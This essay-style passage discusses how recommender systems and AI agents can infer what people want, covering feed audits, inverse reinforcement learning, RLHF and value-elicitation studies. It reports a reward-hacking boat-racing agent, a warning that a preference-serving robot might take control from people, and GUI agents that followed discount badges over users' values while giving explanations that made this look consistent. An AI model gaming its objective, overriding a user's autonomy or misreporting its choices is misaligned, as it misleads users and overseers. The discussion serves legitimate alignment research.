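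These differences are much smaller than the one between feeds A and B. Engagement ranking did no worse than the simple alternative on what people said they wanted, except in politics. It kept them on the site longer without giving them much more of what they asked for. The two-selves model would predict roughly this result if some of the extra content were merely moreish. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers only a couple of weeks.

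Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the twenty or so they had judged. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own ranking. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, so people apparently objected to abuse mainly when it targeted their own side.

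This could partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The reduction came from a value the researchers added, though they applied it only where participants had expressed no preference.

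A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examined the X feeds of 715 American users in late 2024. It used a language model to label posts according to a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the results with the general values participants said they held. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

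Epstein and colleagues also found that some behaviour reflects people's values much better than other behaviour. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to argue, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that counts an objection as interest will show people more of what they object to. This could plausibly explain the mismatch, but the researchers haven't tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 participants.

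### Feeds built for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond to them as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but didn't engage with such posts significantly more.

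The study can't show how common this gap is, because it deliberately excluded people without one. It interviewed 20 people, aged 19 to 24. The threshold for qualifying was also low, since a person only had to engage with a low-quality kind of post after giving it at most one coin. Anyone who divided ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts would give most of them one.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three invented people, such as a curious 18-year-old with no settled politics, and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. They resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants mostly said they preferred their own feeds, but this is weak evidence, because they had just built those feeds and the feed they compared them with wasn't tailored to anyone.

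Their feeds also had about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked feeds. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences needn't produce echo chambers. But Milli's participants, who were judging tweets for themselves, tended to leave out those from the other political side. Someone can think an undecided 18-year-old ought to read both sides without wanting to do so themselves. Kim and colleagues had participants build feeds for another person because this makes it easier to be candid, but it may also reveal what people think others should want.

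Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them did it on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they ended up favouring controversial posts. A system that followed these two participants' choices exactly would not have given them the feeds they wanted.

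### One video, six explanations

Brown argues that the problem lies in behavioural data itself rather than in any particular formula. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two. He may think it a waste of time and prefer the one he skipped, or he may prefer something else. He may have stopped scrolling because his wife spoke to him, or have watched because he hated the video. A system that records only the twelve seconds treats all six cases alike.

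Brown draws on Frankfurt and concludes that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on signals that carry little information about those desires. A system meant to respect them would almost certainly have to ask people what they want. It might use short surveys, let people add feeds from other organisations, or let them say in conversation what they would like to see.

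This is convincing for twelve seconds of viewing, but deleting an app, setting a time limit and pressing "show less" are also behaviour, and they are better evidence of what a person endorses than a pause is. The audit of X suggests that a company could get closer to people's values just by giving more weight to reposts and less to replies. But the researchers found this out by asking people about their values first. Even a company that ranks posts entirely by behaviour needs to ask some people what they value to learn which behaviour to trust.

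The choice of question also matters. Milli's participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets of a certain kind, which is a first-order preference. A man who loves celebrity gossip and wishes he didn't could truthfully say yes. Even if he said he wanted to lose his taste for gossip, that wouldn't settle what to show him tonight. As with the smoker's cigarettes, that depends on whether going without gossip would change what he wants.

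Brown sees another risk in giving people only what they ask for. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have asked for either. Brown proposes that the system show her the pattern it has found and let her choose whether to see more of the same. This would also help people who misread their recommendations, which may reflect only the neighbourhood they live in.

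### When answers mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say they want, partly because what people say can be a poor predictor of what they do. A man might request long documentaries because he likes to think of himself as someone who watches them, then close the app whenever one appears. He may endorse watching them and fail to follow through, or he may have an ambition he would drop if he thought about it. His request alone doesn't show which, and the errors people make in explaining their own choices are a reason not to assume that he endorses watching them.

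Answering also takes effort. Many people see no point in using the controls that feeds already provide, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. A company that relied on answers alone would learn mostly about the few people willing to give them. Answers also go out of date. One of Kim's participants said that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. Someone who asks for election news in October may be sick of it by December, and her clicks might show this before she thinks to change her settings.

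Companies can combine the two kinds of evidence by asking a small number of people about a few posts, then training a model to predict what everyone else would say. The journal version of the Twitter audit (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use such predictions in their rankings, and that doing so can make users more likely to keep coming back. This agreement is the closest Milli and colleagues come to field evidence for ranking by stated preference, but it is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Milli and colleagues add that platforms still give these predictions only a small role.

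Returning to an app is also behaviour, but it may be a better guide to what people want than how long they stay. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but only the reflective self decides to open the app. But real people also open apps out of habit, as the sleeper may when she reaches for her phone in bed. A company that measured success by her return the next night could still conclude that she was satisfied when she was repeating a habit she wants to break.

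## How can an agent be given a goal when choices and values disagree?

A feed only has to predict which video the sleeper will watch next. An assistant that answers her messages and manages her evenings also needs an objective, and stating or teaching that objective is called *goal specification*. Engineers often write the objective by hand as a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, but it is easy to get wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and never finished the course, because crashing around in circles earned it a high score.

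Another approach is to learn the objective from a person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which dates back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, instead searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This is harder than copying the behaviour, but an assistant that copied the sleeper would copy her mistakes too, and would have nothing to copy in a situation she had never faced.

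### Inferring wants from noisy choices

To infer what someone wants from what she does, a program needs an assumption about how people get from one to the other. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the options differ more in value:

P(option) ∝ exp(b × reward)

Here b measures how reliable the person is. If b is 0, she chooses at random, and if b is very large, she almost always chooses the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, called *Boltzmann rationality*, as the field's most common model of noisy choice.

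Suppose a program sees the sleeper choose between videos and sleep at eleven o'clock on 20 nights, and she watches videos on 16 of them. She is four times as likely to watch as to sleep, so

exp(b × (reward of videos − reward of sleep)) = 4,

and b times the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If b is 1, the videos are worth 1.39 units more to her than sleep. Another 20 nights like these would only make the program more certain. The model allows for occasional slips, but if someone picks one of two options more than half the time, it always gives that option the higher reward. It therefore treats her four early nights as the mistakes.

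Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that the model fails when people err systematically, and they developed a method that estimates a person's biases and preferences together. Suppose the program already knows that an evening of videos gives the sleeper 3 units of enjoyment, and wants to know how many units, c, tomorrow's tiredness costs her. If she weights tomorrow's costs by β, as in Laibson's formula, and b is still 1, her 16 late nights imply that

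3 − βc = 1.39.

If β is 1, c is 1.61, and staying up leaves her 1.39 units better off. If β is 0.5, c is 3.22, and staying up leaves her 0.22 units worse off. Based on the same 20 nights, an assistant should play the videos if β is 1 and discourage them if β is 0.5.

The blocking software she bought at six o'clock could help the program decide. Someone who gains from staying up and has no present bias would have no reason to pay five pounds to prevent it. But the purchase helps only if the program already assumes that she either has present bias or makes no systematic errors.

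### Too many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could infer without any assumption about how a person errs, even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour her *policy*, π. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns her reward function, R, into actions, and it includes all her biases. The program has to find a planner and a reward function for which

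p(R) = π.

Many pairs satisfy this equation, and three of them are absurd. They appear below next to a sensible pair and its reverse.

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | She does whatever has the highest reward | Exactly what she does at each moment |
| Perfectly anti-rational | She does whatever has the lowest reward | Anything except what she does |
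| Indifferent | She acts the same way whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Present-biased | She gives too little weight to tomorrow | Both fun and rest |
| Present-biased, reversed | She pursues the opposite of her wants, with the same bias | To avoid both fun and rest |

Under the first explanation, she gets one point for buying the software at six, one for watching videos at eleven, and none for anything else she could have done. All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so further observation can't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much this matters. Whatever an assistant does for her, its plan loses at least half as much as the worst possible plan could under some reward function.

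When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Here simplicity could mean the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the sleeper's behaviour is 10,000 lines long. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function would turn it into a program that reproduces her behaviour. The indifferent pair is almost as short as possible, since it needs only the 10,000 lines plus a few to specify that she ignores rewards and that every reward is zero. The other two absurd pairs are nearly as short.

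A sensible pair of planner and reward function is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each kind of situation, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, as Slovic and Tversky found when they gave people arguments about Allais's gambles. The claim that a sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, since nobody can measure its length without first defining "sensible". The problem of reversal doesn't depend on this claim, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few lines. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish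 a woman who wants rest and pursues it badly from one who hates rest and is even worse at avoiding it.

### Assumptions about human error

People manage to work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they haven't learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A program would need some assumptions of this kind too.

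One candidate is the noisy-choice model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues used as the basis for an influential method in 2008. The model fits some data sets better than perfect rationality does. Evans prefers to specify particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of biases can only be as good as current psychology, and that the program will treat any bias missing from the list as a preference. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that programs could learn the biases along with the preferences, but this requires some limit on the possible biases to rule out the absurd explanations.

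Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time, attention and memory, as when habits save people the effort of planning. A program that assumes this would look for desires that a person with limited resources could be pursuing, and would give more weight to choices the person had deliberated about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it rules out the possibility that people reliably pursue the opposite of what they want.

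Giving more weight to deliberate choices would probably help with the sleeper, who thinks about her evening at lunchtime and reaches for her phone without thinking at night. But Huck Finn deliberated about turning Jim in and lied to protect him on impulse, so a program that relied on deliberation would follow his conscience and turn Jim in. Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of the related idea of treating biases as good solutions to problems people's ancestors faced. It is very hard to apply, and it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

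Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches her choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice bets against Bob at poker. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want him to win and think his confident play means he has the better hand. Her bet fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, the researcher would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

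Even a correct reward function doesn't determine how far an assistant should go. Suppose the assistant correctly concludes that the sleeper wants rest. Locking her devices every night could then serve that objective better than reminding her and letting her decide. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their framework cannot yet represent a person's interest in running her own life.

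### What a comparison records

Developers of language models have mostly relied on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rater, usually a paid contractor, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) described preference-based methods like this one as the most popular way to align language models at the time.

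The noisy-choice model is again the usual way to turn choices into scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, A's score should be ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. A newer method, *direct preference optimisation*, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *constitutional AI*, a language model makes the comparisons, guided by a short list of written principles.

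Suppose that at midnight the sleeper asks a chatbot to recommend another series. Answer A recommends one. Answer B does too, but reminds her that she wanted to be asleep by eleven. A rater picks A. He might enjoy reading it more, or think he would want it in her place. Or he might think B is better for her but believe his instructions tell him to reward direct answers. The comparison records that he picked A but not why.

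It also records his preference, not the sleeper's. She could do the rating herself, but she might pick A at midnight and B the next morning. Learning her second-order preference would take a different question, such as which answer she would like to prefer.

Carefully designed comparisons can distinguish people who want a recommended decision from people who share the reasoning behind it. An ordinary comparison between two answers usually doesn't separate these groups. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then received AI advice on everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had four possible replies, which paired one of two decisions with one of two values as the reason for it.

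### The case against preferences, and for them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much AI alignment work relies too heavily on preferences. They identify four theses behind this approach and say most methods assume at least two of them.

| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent | People make systematic errors, and some of their values resist comparison | Model limited resources, incomplete preferences and the reasons behind choices |
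| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Build tools whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task |
| An AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences | Her preferences change and conflict between situations | Follow the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant |
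| An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not track what is good for people or acceptable to them | Have the people affected agree on norms for different systems |

In their account, people make choices in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by separate standards, then weighs these evaluations against one another if she can, and finally decides. The sleeper might judge an evening by how much fun it is, how rested it leaves her and whether it is fair to her colleague. A single score would hide these standards, and an assistant that had learned only the score might be unable to adjust if her colleague went on holiday.

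The third thesis matters most for the sleeper. If her preferences at lunchtime and at midnight conflict, telling an assistant to satisfy her preferences doesn't tell it which ones to satisfy. A good assistant might remind her once about her bedtime and then play the video if she still wanted it. This seems sensible, but another person might think a good assistant would refuse, so there has to be some way to decide what counts as good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people concerned negotiate the standard, though those people would presumably begin by stating their preferences.

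That is a good reason not to give up on preferences. A theory that starts from what a person prefers also gives her some protection against people who think they know better than she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" in the social sciences. They accept that learned reward functions can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade values off against each other.

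A defender could also answer some of the objections by allowing richer preferences. The sleeper can prefer to keep a promise, to be treated as an adult, or to want videos less, and a utility function over whole histories could include all of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such a function can fit any behavior. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that assigns a utility of 1 to buying exactly those fruits in that order explains the choice. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational explanation. Preferences therefore seem indispensable as evidence of what people value, but an assistant can't use them without assumptions about where they came from.

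Researchers rarely make those assumptions explicit. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and that the papers rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The review started from Zhi-Xuan's critique and looked at influential papers, so it was likely to find examples of what that critique describes. A paper can improve a training method without defining values, but one that claims its method aligns a model with human values should give some account of what those are. Ahmed and colleagues also note that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and with language models that judge other models' answers. They worry that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a model.

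### Asking people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values directly. They define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about beyond the choice itself.

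They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time when they had acted on the value behind it and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a *values card*, which participants could edit.

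Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value.

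Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and the process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. The arrows formed only one small loop. The researchers also checked whether the process brings out relevant experience. Among women who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

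These results suggest that people can discuss values across political divides without getting stuck on slogans, but they are weaker evidence that the graph captures what people endorse. Johansson and Hall found that many people will defend an answer they never gave, so some participants may have approved a card mainly because GPT-4 had phrased it well. The researchers wrote the instructions for the stories so that each change of value would seem like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. The finding about "Informed Autonomy" concerns only one value in one of the three scenarios.

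Participants were also as likely to choose cards written for other scenarios (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values generalise. It could also mean that some cards are vague enough to suit almost any scenario, a criticism they make of written constitutions. They did not train a model on the graph in this study.

An interview might work better for the sleeper than a record of her viewing, because it could establish whether she stays up for the videos or for an hour to herself. A card about time to herself would suggest that the assistant should protect an hour before dinner, which it could not learn from her clicks or her bedtime rule. The card would still not settle what the assistant should do at midnight if she had missed that hour.

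### From cards to principles

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the project to companies, markets and governments. They argue that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that attempts to filter these out rely on judgements from outside the theory of preferences. They want *thick models of value*, which would limit what can count as a value and record how one value supports another. They admit the work is "still mostly theoretical".

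They also criticize the principles that developers publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitutions used in constitutional AI. Suppose a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, and one of the model's principles is to be helpful. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The principle doesn't determine which kind of help matters. A more specific principle, such as "serve what users would want on reflection", would at least direct the model to the right question. But the model would have to guess what the student would want, and the student might on reflection care about passing and not about the subject.

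Thick models would face a similar difficulty. Edelman and colleagues want these models to separate values such as love and community from tastes and addictions. The sleeper's late-night videos could be an addiction, a taste or her only time to herself. Someone would have to decide which before the model could classify them.

Several projects from 2026 have tried other ways of asking. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people kept diaries of unsatisfactory exchanges with AI systems, then worked out why each had mattered and what was at stake. The researchers told them that a value is a principle or commitment, and that liking blue better than brown is only a taste. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 people which of two constitutions they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 judged individual principles in a similar way. It is useful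 to ask both questions because people may want one thing for themselves and another for everyone else, as with the news feeds that Kim's participants built.

*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a system that infers people's values from casual conversation and shows them the result as a chart. When the chart differed from what participants had said about themselves, the researchers asked whether the chart was wrong or had revealed a blind spot. Participants' answers can't settle this, because someone with a blind spot would be likely to say the chart was wrong.

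### When a model's principles and choices diverge

Even a well-chosen principle is of limited use if a model states it and then chooses differently. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested for this with 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness. One was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked a model each question in ten wordings, then gave it specific choices, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve to spare five pedestrians and hit one or two other people.

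Between the general question and the specific cases, the probability of choosing by a given principle changed by an average of 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's choices reversed completely.

Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching cases, the model is told that it is Peter or Kate and asked which of two people it likes. A model could consistently answer that most people care more about looks and that Peter doesn't. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and its matching case has the model choose "he" or "she" for a nurse. This pair is a better test, though it gives the model no neutral option. Both models date from the first half of 2025,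 so the figures may not hold for their successors.

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of shopping, travel and housing websites and tested four agents on 14 tasks. They gave the agents either one of 12 values or preferences to follow or no guidance. The agents generally acted on the guidance, for example by using filters that matched it. Without guidance, they favoured cheap and conventional options and took the shortest route to finish the task. When the researchers added discount labels and "best seller" badges to some products, the agents often followed these instead of the user's values, then gave explanations that made the choice seem consistent with those values.

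This resembles the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right and praised their quality. It matters more here because a user who reads only the explanation would think the agent had done as she asked. A discount can be a good reason for a frugal user to buy something, so each choice has to be judged against the value the agent was given.

None of this shows that language models are akratic. An akratic person still judges that she should stop while she carries on. Gu and colleagues asked the general and specific questions in separate sessions, because a model's answers are often consistent with earlier ones in the same session. The models therefore had no access to an earlier statement when they chose. The values that researchers measure may also be too unstable for a model to act against. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which models' answers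 formed a coherent set of values only when the prompt gave them a person to imitate. It also describes a 2025 study which found that the results of tests of models' cultural values often reflect the design of the test.

Someone choosing an assistant faces the same practical problem whether or not the model has values of its own. If the sleeper asks at lunchtime whether it will respect her bedtime, its answer is weak evidence of what it will do, and she would learn more by asking it for a video at midnight.
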